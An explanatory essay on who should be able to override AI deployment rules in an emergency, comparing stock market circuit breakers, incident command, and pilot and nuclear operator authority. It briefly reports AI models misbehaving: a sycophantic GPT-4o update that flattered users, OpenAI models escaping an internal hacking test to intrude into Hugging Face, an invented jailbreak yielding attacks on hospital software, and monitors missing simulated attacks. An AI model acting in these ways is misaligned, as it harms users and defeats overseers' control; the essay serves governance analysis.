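# Who should be able to override normal AI deployment rules in an emergency

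## What does it mean to override AI deployment rules, and who could do it?

An override of AI deployment rules is a temporary departure from the standing rules for an AI model, made outside the usual approval process. *Deployment rules* set out who may use a model, for what, with which safeguards, and after which tests and approvals. They apply to developers and deployers. A *developer* trains a model and usually runs it for others, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. A *deployer* uses someone else's model in its own products or work, like a bank that sorts loan applications with one. People write deployment rules in advance and change them slowly. That slowness usually helps, but it becomes a problem when something happens that the rules' writers did not foresee and somebody has to depart from the rules within hours or minutes.

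### What the rules consist of

Some of the rules govern release. OpenAI (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, described the checks it ran at the time on new versions of the models in ChatGPT: automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, safety tests that a version had to pass, sessions in which experienced staff talked to the model, and a trial with a small number of users. The next step is sign-off under OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the term for a developer's published policy on severe risks. In the 2025 version, the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also requires the company to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and under what foreseeable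 conditions that reasoning may stop holding.

Other rules apply for as long as the model is in use. Developers stage access, opening the riskiest functions only to customers they have vetted. Usage policies forbid certain applications, and rate limits cap each customer's hourly or daily requests. Safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check requests and answers in real time and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a classifier flags a biology question to Claude Fable 5, the system sends the question to a weaker model. No single layer is reliable, so Anthropic also trains the model to decline dangerous requests and later searches for patterns of misuse.

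An *anomaly* is an event or signal that the deployment rules did not foresee or that suggests they are failing. A developer may learn of one through automated monitoring, employees, user complaints, regulators or journalists, which are the channels OpenAI lists. Some anomalies are easy to miss. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that had done well in tests and pleased trial users. A few expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. The release process had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and endorse whatever they say, and the new version was quite sycophantic. The rollout finished on a Friday, and the problem was clear by Sunday. That night staff rewrote the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. This took about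 another 24 hours, even though OpenAI had full control of the product and faced no attacker.

### One invented afternoon

Suppose a developer offers a model that can write and run computer code. Someone posts online a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards and makes the model produce working attacks on a common brand of hospital records software. No release test covered that phrasing. Half an hour later, the developer's monitoring shows ten times the usual number of suspicious coding requests. The engineer on duty looks at a sample and cannot tell whether the requests come from criminals or from a university security class working on an assignment.

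At half past two, a hospital group reports intruders in its records system. Retraining the classifier would be a lasting fix, but the deployment rules require a week of tests and a committee's approval before the new version goes live. The engineer could instead switch off the code-running function for every customer at once. But an ambulance service relies on that function to plan its crews' routes, and its dispatchers would have to plan them by hand in the middle of a shift.

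At twenty past three the hospital group calls again. Its security staff have been pasting the intruders' commands into the model to find out what the intruders did, but the classifier blocks every request because the commands are part of a real attack. The staff ask the developer to lift the classifier for their account. But the intruders have stolen passwords from the hospital, so nobody at the developer can be sure who is asking. It is now nearly four o'clock, and the deployment rules do not name anyone who may decide either matter.

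### Tightening and loosening

Switching off the code-running function would be a *tightening override*, which restricts, slows, withdraws or shuts down a system. Lifting the classifier for the hospital would be a *loosening override*, which permits something the rules normally forbid, such as wider access or skipping a required test.

A developer can tighten the rules on a model without shutting it down. A large model has no single off switch because it runs across many computers, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the options into five groups: a developer can block particular users, limit how often people may use the model, remove capabilities or features, forbid certain applications, or shut the model down. The developer can also combine these. In one of the paper's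 scenarios, it cuts the number of requests per hour for everybody except a list of safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. The ambulance service would belong on that list, but someone would have to draw it up before the emergency.

The developer can usually restore service after a mistaken halt, but a mistaken waiver removes protection, and whatever gets out before the mistake is caught stays out. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a model that explains how to design a new pathogen, where the damage may already be done once the text reaches the user. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users but accepted that because misuse could be catastrophic. It then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts, retraining and testing, and cut the number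 of biology questions that went to the weaker model by about 85%. That loosened the safeguards through the ordinary process, so it was not an override, but the hospital's security staff can't wait several weeks for a change like that.

All this argues for making halts easy and waivers hard, which seems right as a starting point. But a halt can also do serious harm where people depend on the system. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a shutdown could lead to loss of life, and they urge developers and customers to agree beforehand on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, too soon for many other products to depend on them. Developers can no longer count on having so few dependent products when they withdraw a model. When Anthropic disabled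 two models for all customers in June 2026 after a US government order, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cybersecurity and tech industries.

Following the rules can also do harm. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an autonomous AI agent inside its systems. Its responders had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried commercial models, which blocked the work because the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run on their own machines. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for defenders, but according to OpenAI (2026),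 Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and begun reconstructing it when the two companies' teams first connected.

The same incident is also a warning about loosening safeguards. The intruders were OpenAI's own models, which had broken out of an internal test of hacking ability. For that test, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left the usual classifiers off. This was a planned test rather than an emergency override, and the classifiers might not have stopped the models anyway. But anyone who briefly lifts a safeguard in an emergency takes a similar risk, probably with less preparation.

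### Who could hold the authority

O'Brien and colleagues tell developers to define in advance who may decide, but they leave how to divide that authority outside the scope of their paper. There are at least nine candidates, who differ in what they know, how fast they can act and what interest they have in the outcome.

An automatic rule acts within seconds and has no stake in the result, but it responds only to what its detectors measure, and detectors miss a lot. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, the monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten tries and caught only eight every time.

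The engineer on duty sees the live signals and can act in minutes, but has a personal reason to avoid cutting off thousands of customers over a false alarm. A well-chosen default can ease that pressure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one for the company's internal training and testing. A top-priority alert pages the teams on duty, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Microsoft advises organisations to have at least one containment measure that staff can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to learn the cause.

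A safety officer knows the risk assessments behind the rules, can usually decide within hours, and has a professional interest in caution, but is paid by the company. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to appointing one, called the Responsible Scaling Officer, in the first version of its safety policy. The chief executive knows what a halt would cost the whole company, can decide as soon as they are reached, and has the strongest commercial interest of anyone on the list. O'Brien and colleagues give the reasons a company may hesitate to restrict its own model: lost money, legal exposure, reputational damage, and competitors who don't stop.

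The board relies mainly on executives for information, may need a day or more to meet, and has to weigh the organisation's purpose against its owners' financial interests. OpenAI has tried to settle that conflict in advance. Under terms published by Delaware News (2025), a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit arm can halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it, and the company's directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests on questions of safety and security.

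Among parties outside the developer, the deployer knows best what its own users stand to lose. It can often stop its own use within minutes, and it wants to keep its service running and its regulator content. But its power is limited, because the vendor is often the one able to take a system offline. Corporate Compliance Insights observes this of banks, which still answer to the regulators. As the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* page sets out, EU law will nevertheless require deployers to suspend their use of a high-risk system and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

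The cloud host, whose data centres run the model, can cut access quickly. It knows about accounts and traffic but much less about what each customer uses the model for, and it has a commercial interest in keeping the business of both the developer and the customers. The notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) shows that Amazon revoked access to the two Anthropic models in June 2026 because Anthropic asked it to. It is harder to say whether a host should ever do so on its own judgement.

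A regulator can compare several developers, but it depends on them for much of its information and tends to take weeks or longer to act. It has an interest in public safety and in its own standing. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* allows the European Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission's AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer first. The AI Act Service Desk explains that the office prefers to start with technical talks and use its formal powers only if those are not enough.

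A court relies on what the parties prove to it, usually takes weeks or months, and should have no interest in who wins. In late December 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, gained an image-editing feature. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days. The Dutch organisation Offlimits went to court because it found the regulators too slow. On 26 March an Amsterdam court ordered the defendants to stop, with a penalty of €100,000 a day up to a cap that the European Audiovisual Observatory gives as €10 million. Three months is a long time in such a case, but the court did not simply take the company's word. The defendants had categorically denied on 9 March that Grok could still make such content, and Offlimits showed that Grok had made such a video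 the same day.

In general, the candidates who can act within hours work for the developer or do business with it, and the independent ones take longer to act. No candidate knows both what the model is doing and what every customer would lose without it. Any arrangement for emergency authority has to work around these gaps, and it can be judged on five questions.

1. Who may act? The engineer might be free to switch off a function alone, while lifting a classifier might take a second person.
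2. On what trigger? A *trigger condition* states the facts that must hold before anyone may use an override. A tenfold rise in suspicious requests might justify slowing the model but not shutting it down. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when an AI system's escape from human control should set off an emergency response.
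3. How far may the override go? It could cover every customer or one account, and it could spare the ambulance service.
4. For how long? An override with an *expiry date* lapses at a set moment unless someone renews it, so that the hospital's exemption does not survive into the following month because everybody forgot about it.
5. Who reviews it? The engineer who made the decision at four o'clock should not be the only person who later judges whether it was right.

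## When should a halt be automatic? The lesson of stock market circuit breakers

An automatic rule is the fastest of the candidates for emergency authority, and US stock exchanges have used one since 1988. A *circuit breaker* halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. On the exchanges, it halts trading when share prices fall by a set amount from the previous day's close. Nobody has to approve the halt at the time, because the exchanges and their regulator set the rule in advance.

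### How the US rule works

The market-wide rule uses the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, lists the current thresholds on its page *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*. A fall of 7% stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. From 3:25 p.m. only the 20% threshold applies, so that the market can close in an orderly way at 4 p.m. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, so trading doesn't stop repeatedly when the fall hovers around 7%.

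The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges and advisers from trading firms, describes how a halt works. Before the market opens, a central data processor converts the three percentages into index values. From 9:30 a.m. it receives a new index value every second. When the index falls to the first threshold, the processor alerts the exchanges, and they stop trading in more than 9,000 stocks and funds and about 900,000 options. After 15 minutes, each stock's home exchange holds an auction among the waiting buyers and sellers to set a price for restarting trading. The other exchanges wait for that auction before they trade the stock again.

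Staff at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where investors trade futures on the index, still halt trading by hand after they hear about the stock market halt on a conference call. In March 2020 this took about a minute each time, and investors traded about 4,400 contracts during those delays.

A separate rule, limit up-limit down, covers individual stocks. It forbids trades outside a band around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most stocks the band extends 5%, 10% or 20% above and below the average, depending on the type of stock and its price. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes in that stock only. Because the band moves with the average, a stock can still fall a long way if it falls slowly.

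### Who chose the numbers

Stock exchanges propose the thresholds for halting trading, and the SEC approves them. The exchanges have had to revise these thresholds several times, as the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) recounts. The first thresholds followed the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day. A presidential task force argued for planned halts because the alternative was "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The exchanges set the thresholds at falls of 250 and 400 points, which were then equal to 12% and 19% of the index. But share prices rose, and by 1996 the same falls were equal to only 4.5% and 7%.

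The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points in early 1997. That October the breaker tripped for the first time, after a fall of about 4.5%. Trading resumed half an hour later, prices kept falling, and the second trigger closed the market for the day. SEC staff later noted that the market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, so a fall of that size was hardly a reason to stop trading. The exchanges then switched to percentage triggers of 10%, 20% and 30%. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, prices dropped about 9% and recovered within minutes, and the breaker didn't trip. The present triggers date from 2012 and are roughly a compromise between tripping too easily, as in 1997, and not tripping at all, as in 2010.

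The SEC made the circuit breakers permanent only in 2022, after the exchanges had seen them work. Under the rules it approved, the exchanges must analyse every halt and report within six months. They must also review the rule after any market fall of more than 5%, even if it did not trigger a halt. Larger trading firms must take part in a test at least once a year.

Other countries use different thresholds, such as South Korea's 8%, 15% and 20%. The fall there has to last a full minute, which filters out momentary dips (Xinhua, *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs*, 2026). Even so, the breaker on Korea's main index tripped for the eighth time in 2026 on 29 July (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026). It tripped again on 15 October (Silva, *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading*, 2026). The US rule tripped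 on four days in its first ten years. A threshold meant for emergencies can interrupt trading regularly when the market is volatile.

### March 2020, August 2015 and China

All four US halts came in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, and all were at the 7% level. These are the times and falls that the MWCB Working Group recorded:

| Date in March 2020 | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
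|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The halts went well mechanically. Exchange staff and regulators were already on a shared call before each one began, and every stock in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt ending. The working group thought the halts had also calmed the market, because quoted prices jumped around less afterwards, but the SEC called that evidence inconclusive. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices usually swing most, so the market might have settled down anyway. But the SEC found no sign of harm, and approved the rule on that basis.

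The morning of 24 August 2015 went much worse. The SEC staff's research note, summarised in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, found that the official S&P 500 fell by only 5.2%, so the market-wide breaker didn't trip. But the largest fund that tracks the index fell by 7.8%. The New York Stock Exchange had been slow to open many stocks, and the index still used Friday's closing price for each unopened stock. Calculated from live prices, the index fell by 8%, which would have triggered a halt. The index provider later changed its method.

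Meanwhile the single-stock rule triggered 1,278 halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like a single stock, were hit hardest. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) counted pauses in 302 of 1,569 funds. Traders struggled to value the funds while so many of the underlying stocks weren't trading, so safeguards in one part of the market helped to set off safeguards in another. One exchange's limits on reopening prices also kept funds from rebounding quickly and may have caused further halts, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible For August ETF Rout, SEC Says*.

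On 4 January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both thresholds that day. It hit them again on 7 January, within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the rule that evening. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility.

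### Can a halt cause the fall it is supposed to stop?

Suppose the index is down 6% and trading stops at 7%. An investor who was thinking of selling tomorrow may sell now, before trading stops. If enough investors do the same, their selling pushes the drop to 7% and triggers the halt. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) compared a mathematical model of a market with and without a circuit breaker. With one, volatility rose drastically and trading activity spiked as prices neared the threshold, which made a halt more likely. In the 2017 version by Chen, Petukhov and Wang, the breaker also tended to lower share prices. Investors who can't adjust their holdings during a halt have a reason to cut their risk before it. Chen and colleagues report that market data support the model. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers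 and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found something similar in a small group of stocks during a market collapse. These stocks also had a limit on how far they could rise in a day, and by one measure the pull of that limit grew six-fold as the index came within 3% of the market-wide trigger.

There is also evidence on the other side. The World Federation of Exchanges studied trading around the March 2020 halts and found that traders tended to hold back just before them, which doesn't look like panic. The MWCB Working Group noted that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without going on to 7%, and that on the halt days it fell well past 7% after trading resumed. It concluded that the trigger wasn't pulling prices towards it. That inference is weak, because where prices ended up is little evidence of whether traders hurried as the index approached 7%. Both bodies also represent exchanges,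 which run the halts, and four halts in ten days is a small sample.

The findings may conflict less than they appear to. Under the Chinese rule, a trader who waited out the first halt would be locked in until the next day if the market fell just two more percentage points. The American rule of 1997 had a similar flaw, and some in the industry blamed it for the selling after the first halt. Under the present US rule, the first halt lasts 15 minutes and the market closes for the day only if it falls 20%, so traders have much less reason to rush. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes another way to weaken the effect, which is to base the halt on how volatile prices are instead of how far they have fallen.

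### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Market-wide halts protect against a falling market but offer little protection against a software failure at a single firm. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had such a failure on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the sequence of events.

In the days before, Knight had installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once activated it. The old function was also broken. It was meant to divide a large order into small ones and stop when they added up to the right total, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that kept count.

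When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, and the server began sending small orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes it sent millions of them and traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Getting out of these positions cost Knight more than $460 million.

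From about 8 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the old function, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff could see a huge position building up in an internal account. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, so staff had to remember it, and the screen lagged when trading was heavy.

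So the decision fell to the technology team, who tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that its staff had needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market". The firm had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for this router. The SEC fined Knight $12 million.

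An engineer would understandably hesitate to disconnect a broker of that size at the start of the trading day. A cap on the number of orders would have done it automatically. The system would only have had to detect that far more orders were leaving the router than had gone in, without identifying the fault.

### What AI services can borrow

AI agents can also repeat a mistake quickly. A developer or deployer can't easily measure whether an agent is doing harm, but it can count the emails the agent sends, the files it deletes and the money it spends, and stop the agent when any of these is far more than the task requires. This is probably the best use of an automatic halt, because these quantities are easy to count, an agent can do a lot of damage in a few minutes, and a short pause does little harm.

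An automatic rule also lets people debate the threshold before an emergency. The exchanges and the SEC have debated theirs for more than thirty years in public filings, with data, and don't have to do so while prices are falling. If the developer in the hypothetical hospital case had decided beforehand that a tenfold rise in suspicious requests would automatically slow the code-running function, the engineer on duty would only have to deal with the consequences and wouldn't be responsible for a false alarm. OpenAI's 30-minute default for internal tests is close to an automatic rule, although people still carry out the pause.

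An automatic halt also needs a plan for restarting. On 18 March 2020 the New York Stock Exchange told its customers that trading would resume at 13:11:17. AI customers would benefit from similar notice. An ambulance service that plans routes with the model could work around a 15-minute pause, but would have to reorganise the shift if it didn't know how long the pause would last. An AI developer needs to set a condition for restarting as well as a time, because a pause gives traders time to think but doesn't fix a flaw in a model's safeguards. For example, the developer might have to show that the safeguards now block the phrasing that caused the trouble, and then readmit customers in stages. The trouble restarting trading in August 2015 is a reason to test the restart as carefully as the halt.

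### Where the comparison breaks down

Harm from AI has no equivalent of the S&P 500, which everyone in the market accepts as the measure of how far prices have fallen. A count of suspicious requests would include both criminals and students in a university security class, and it would omit whatever the detectors miss, which was a lot in Anthropic's own tests. Even the S&P 500 failed as a measure in August 2015, because some of the prices used to calculate it were three days old.

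The exchanges also halt together. If one halted alone, traders could move to another. No rule coordinates a halt across AI developers, so when one halts, its users can switch to another, as Hugging Face's responders did when commercial models refused to help them. If thousands of customers switched at once, their traffic could trigger the next service's limits, much as one set of halts contributed to another in 2015.

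The most serious difference may be how easily someone could trigger the halt on purpose. Setting off the US breaker would require pushing the whole American stock market down by 7%, while an attacker may need only a script and a few hundred accounts to multiply suspicious requests to a model by ten. Anyone who wanted the ambulance service to lose its route planning could do so this way. A more patient attacker could learn the threshold and stay just under it. Keeping the threshold secret would help a little, but customers need to know roughly when they might lose service, and an attacker can find the number by trial and error.

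The single-stock rule suggests a better defence: an automatic response can be limited to the account or function that triggered it, just as trading in one stock can pause while the exchange stays open. If new accounts sent a flood of suspicious requests, the system would slow those accounts without affecting the ambulance service. Halting service for every customer does much more harm if it is a mistake, so a person should confirm it when the signals are this easy to fake.

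### Could an automatic rule loosen a safeguard?

The exchanges do loosen some protections automatically. The price bands double in width for many stocks during the last 25 minutes of the day, and the 7% and 13% halts stop applying at 3:25 p.m. But these changes are part of the ordinary rules, which the SEC approved in advance, and they follow the clock, which no trader can influence. Ending a halt also loosens protections in a sense, though it only restores the ones that applied before.

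Automatically lowering a safeguard in an emergency is quite different from automatically halting a system. If a rule lifted the classifier for any hospital that reported a break-in, the intruders could file the report themselves with stolen passwords. Similarly, if a system lets requests through unchecked while its classifier is down, attackers have a reason to crash the classifier, so it is safer to send the requests to a weaker model or refuse them. Some honest users will lose service, but an automatic rule that wrongly lifted a safeguard would repeat the mistake for everyone who met its conditions. An automatic rule can reasonably restore a system's normal protections, but before the developer lowers them for the hospital's security staff, someone should call the hospital on a number that the developer had on file before the break-in.

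## When should one named person take charge? Incident commanders, pilots and reactor operators

An automatic rule can slow a model down, but it can't confirm that the caller works for the hospital. Somebody at the developer has to judge that, and in the hypothetical case nobody had the authority to act on that judgment. Emergency services deal with this by naming an *incident commander*, one person who takes charge of the response until the incident ends. In aviation and nuclear power, certain people may also break safety rules on the spot when following them would be dangerous.

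### The Californian fires of 1970

Over 13 days in 1970, fires in California killed 16 people, destroyed 700 structures and burned more than half a million acres. The fire agencies cooperated as best they could but had trouble communicating and coordinating, according to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*. The U.S. Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)* lists problems with how agencies managed large wildfires at the time: too many people reported to one supervisor, radios were incompatible, and lines of authority were unclear. Probably the worst problem was that nobody had clearly stated the goals of the response.

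Congress paid for research in 1971, and the Forest Service joined state and local fire agencies in the FIRESCOPE programme. The agencies agreed on common terms and procedures in 1976 and used parts of the new Incident Command System on several wildfires in 1978. By 1981 the major fire agencies of southern California were using it widely, and increasingly for incidents other than fires. FIRESCOPE later became the model for the National Incident Management System, as Cal OES's *The History of FIRESCOPE in California* recounts. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) now teaches that system to responders across the United States.

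### What the commander controls

The first responder to arrive must take command and size up the situation by finding out what has happened, who is in danger and what help is needed, according to FEMA's *Lesson 3 Overview*. If the developer in the hypothetical case had followed this rule, the engineer on duty would have taken command at the first alert instead of wondering at four o'clock who was supposed to decide.

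Someone better qualified can take over command later. Agencies choose commanders for their qualifications and experience, so a senior official who turns up at a fire doesn't take charge merely by outranking the commander. A deputy must have the same qualifications and be ready to step in. FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic* says that when command changes hands, the new commander should always get a briefing and everyone working on the incident should be told. Each person reports to only one supervisor, so nobody has to choose between conflicting orders. As a guideline, FEMA recommends about five subordinates per supervisor. A commander with many more than that can appoint supervisors to manage parts of the response.

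The commander sets objectives that people can check, and for larger incidents writes them into a plan. FEMA's example is to establish a controlled perimeter within 45 minutes, by 6 p.m. In the hypothetical case, an objective might be that by 3:15 the model no longer produces attacks on hospital software and the ambulance service has not been interrupted. The commander would also choose the general strategy, such as restricting new accounts, and leave the technical details to whoever runs operations. FEMA ranks saving lives first, stabilising the incident second and preserving property third, and a company's revenue would presumably rank with property.

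A safety officer answers to the incident commander but can halt an unsafe act without waiting for the commander to agree.

A fire chief can usually command the response to a burning building as part of the job. If an incident exceeds the commander's normal authority, an elected official, an agency head or, in a private company, the chief executive has to delegate more, ideally in writing. FEMA's sample form gives the commander "full authority and responsibility for managing the incident activities" within agency policy. It also names the person the commander answers to and a stand-in for that person, and has space for financial limits and specific instructions. The commander keeps the authority until the incident ends, a relief commander takes over, or the official removes the commander for just cause. The official remains responsible for the incident throughout, so a chief executive who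 delegated this authority would still be answerable for the result.

### Google's version for software

Software companies borrowed the system to manage outages. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google staff, describes an invented outage that goes badly because nobody is managing it. The engineer on duty is busy with the technical problem, managers keep interrupting her to ask for news, and a colleague makes a change without telling her, which makes things worse. Knight Capital's staff made a similar mistake in 2012, when they removed working code from seven servers while the trading system was still running.

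Google divides up the work that overwhelmed the engineer. The commander assigns roles and keeps a shared document on the state of the incident. One operations team makes all changes to the system, and someone else keeps managers and users informed. The commander holds every role that nobody else has taken on. To hand over, the commander explicitly tells the successor that they are now in command, and stays on the call until the successor confirms it. Google's staff also advise declaring an incident early, for example when a second team has to help or when customers can see the fault.

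An outage is easier to manage than misuse of an AI model in one respect. Everyone in the company wants the service back, so the commander's orders rarely conflict with the company's interest in revenue. But when criminals are using a model to attack hospitals, the commander may need to shut down a service that is working and making money.

### Pilots and reactor operators can break the rules

A delegation that operates within agency policy puts one person in charge but doesn't let that person depart from the policy, whereas a pilot can depart from the rules in an emergency. *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, section 91.3 of the US aviation rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, makes the pilot in command the "final authority" on the operation of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any rule in that part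 of the regulations "to the extent required to meet that emergency".

If a plane loses cabin pressure, for instance, the pilot can descend at once without approval from air traffic control or anyone else. The problem doesn't have to be on a list of recognised emergencies. But the pilot may depart from the rules only as far as the emergency requires, so an unrelated shortcut on the way to the airport isn't covered. A pilot who departs from an air traffic clearance must notify controllers as soon as possible and get an amended one, according to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), guidance from the US aviation regulator. The regulator can also ask for a written report afterwards.

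US nuclear plants had no such freedom until the 1980s. A reactor's licence comes with *technical specifications*, which limit how the plant runs and tell staff what to do when equipment fails. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which issues the licences, allowed no departures from these under any circumstances. When the NRC (1982) proposed to change this, it gave an example from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Staff there needed to close off the accumulators, tanks that use pressurised nitrogen to push water into the reactor, to keep the nitrogen out of the core. Nobody had foreseen this when the plant got its licence, and the specifications prohibited it. The NRC added that operators were "understandably reluctant" to go against their licences.

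The final rule followed in 1983 and is now in paragraphs 50.54(x) and (y) of the Code of Federal Regulations. In an emergency, a plant may take "reasonable action that departs from a license condition or a technical specification", but only if the action is "immediately needed to protect the public health and safety" and no adequate alternative within the licence is "immediately apparent". A licensed senior operator, at minimum, must approve it beforehand. The NRC kept the power in almost the same words in its newer reactor rules, under *Facility licensee requirements* in the same code.

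The plant must tell the NRC of any such departure from its technical specifications as soon as practical, and always within an hour. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* also requires the plant to keep reporting as the event develops, including any plant behaviour that staff don't understand. The NRC requires a written report within 60 days.

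### Why the regulator didn't want to be asked first

After Three Mile Island, a review group recommended that the most senior plant and NRC staff available should both agree before anyone departed from a licence. The NRC decided against requiring its own agreement because its staff at the plant might not be qualified to judge the proposed action, and asking them would shift responsibility for safety from the company to the regulator. Getting agreement could also take too long, since the emergency power applied only when the plant couldn't wait for the NRC to amend the licence.

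Deciding who should approve a departure inside the plant was harder. Victor Gilinsky, one of the commissioners, wanted a senior operator to decide because he understood that ordinary operators were not trained or tested on the reasons behind the technical specifications. That makes sense, since it is hard to judge whether breaking a rule is safe without knowing its purpose. But the NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft clarification, explained that the decision passes to more senior company staff if they are available, and that they need neither an operator's licence nor a licensed operator's agreement. Some in the industry had questioned this because an NRC-approved security plan template required the emergency director to get a senior operator's approval. The NRC replied that plants could keep that extra check but didn't have to.

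The emergency power in 50.54(x) also doesn't cover cases where obeying a specification would force a shutdown with no benefit to health or safety. The plant then has to ask the NRC not to enforce the specification for the time being, under a procedure described in the NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants*. The person on the spot can therefore break a rule to protect the public, but needs the regulator's agreement to avoid an unnecessary shutdown. AI companies would do well to copy that distinction, because a developer under commercial pressure could easily describe a costly interruption as an emergency.

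### Protection for a reasonable mistake

The NRC expected to disagree with some of these decisions afterwards. It said it would review each one carefully, but would take enforcement action only if the plant's actions were unreasonable given all the circumstances of the emergency. An operator could therefore make a decision that turned out to be wrong without putting the company in breach.

The NRC acknowledged that its proposal gave plants little guidance on which situations qualified, and gave its own staff no standards for deciding whether to punish a departure. It asked for public comments on both points. An operator in the middle of an accident would have had to guess what the regulator would later consider reasonable. The aviation rule is also broad, but it makes a pilot's deviation lawful as far as the emergency requires it.

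Neither arrangement protects the decision-maker from everyone. The NRC's policy covers only the NRC's own enforcement. It doesn't stop an employer from sidelining an operator who shut down a profitable reactor over a false alarm. An AI company's commander probably has more to fear from the employer than from a regulator.

### How well does incident command work?

The evidence on incident command comes mostly from case studies, because nobody can assign disasters to different management systems at random. Buck, Trainor and Aguirre, in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (2006), studied nine US disasters to which FEMA had sent urban search and rescue teams. They concluded that the system is a partial solution. It worked best when the people using it already formed a community, the work was routine to them, and few new groups and ways of working emerged during the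 response. They doubted that the government's plan to make it the basis of all disaster management would succeed.

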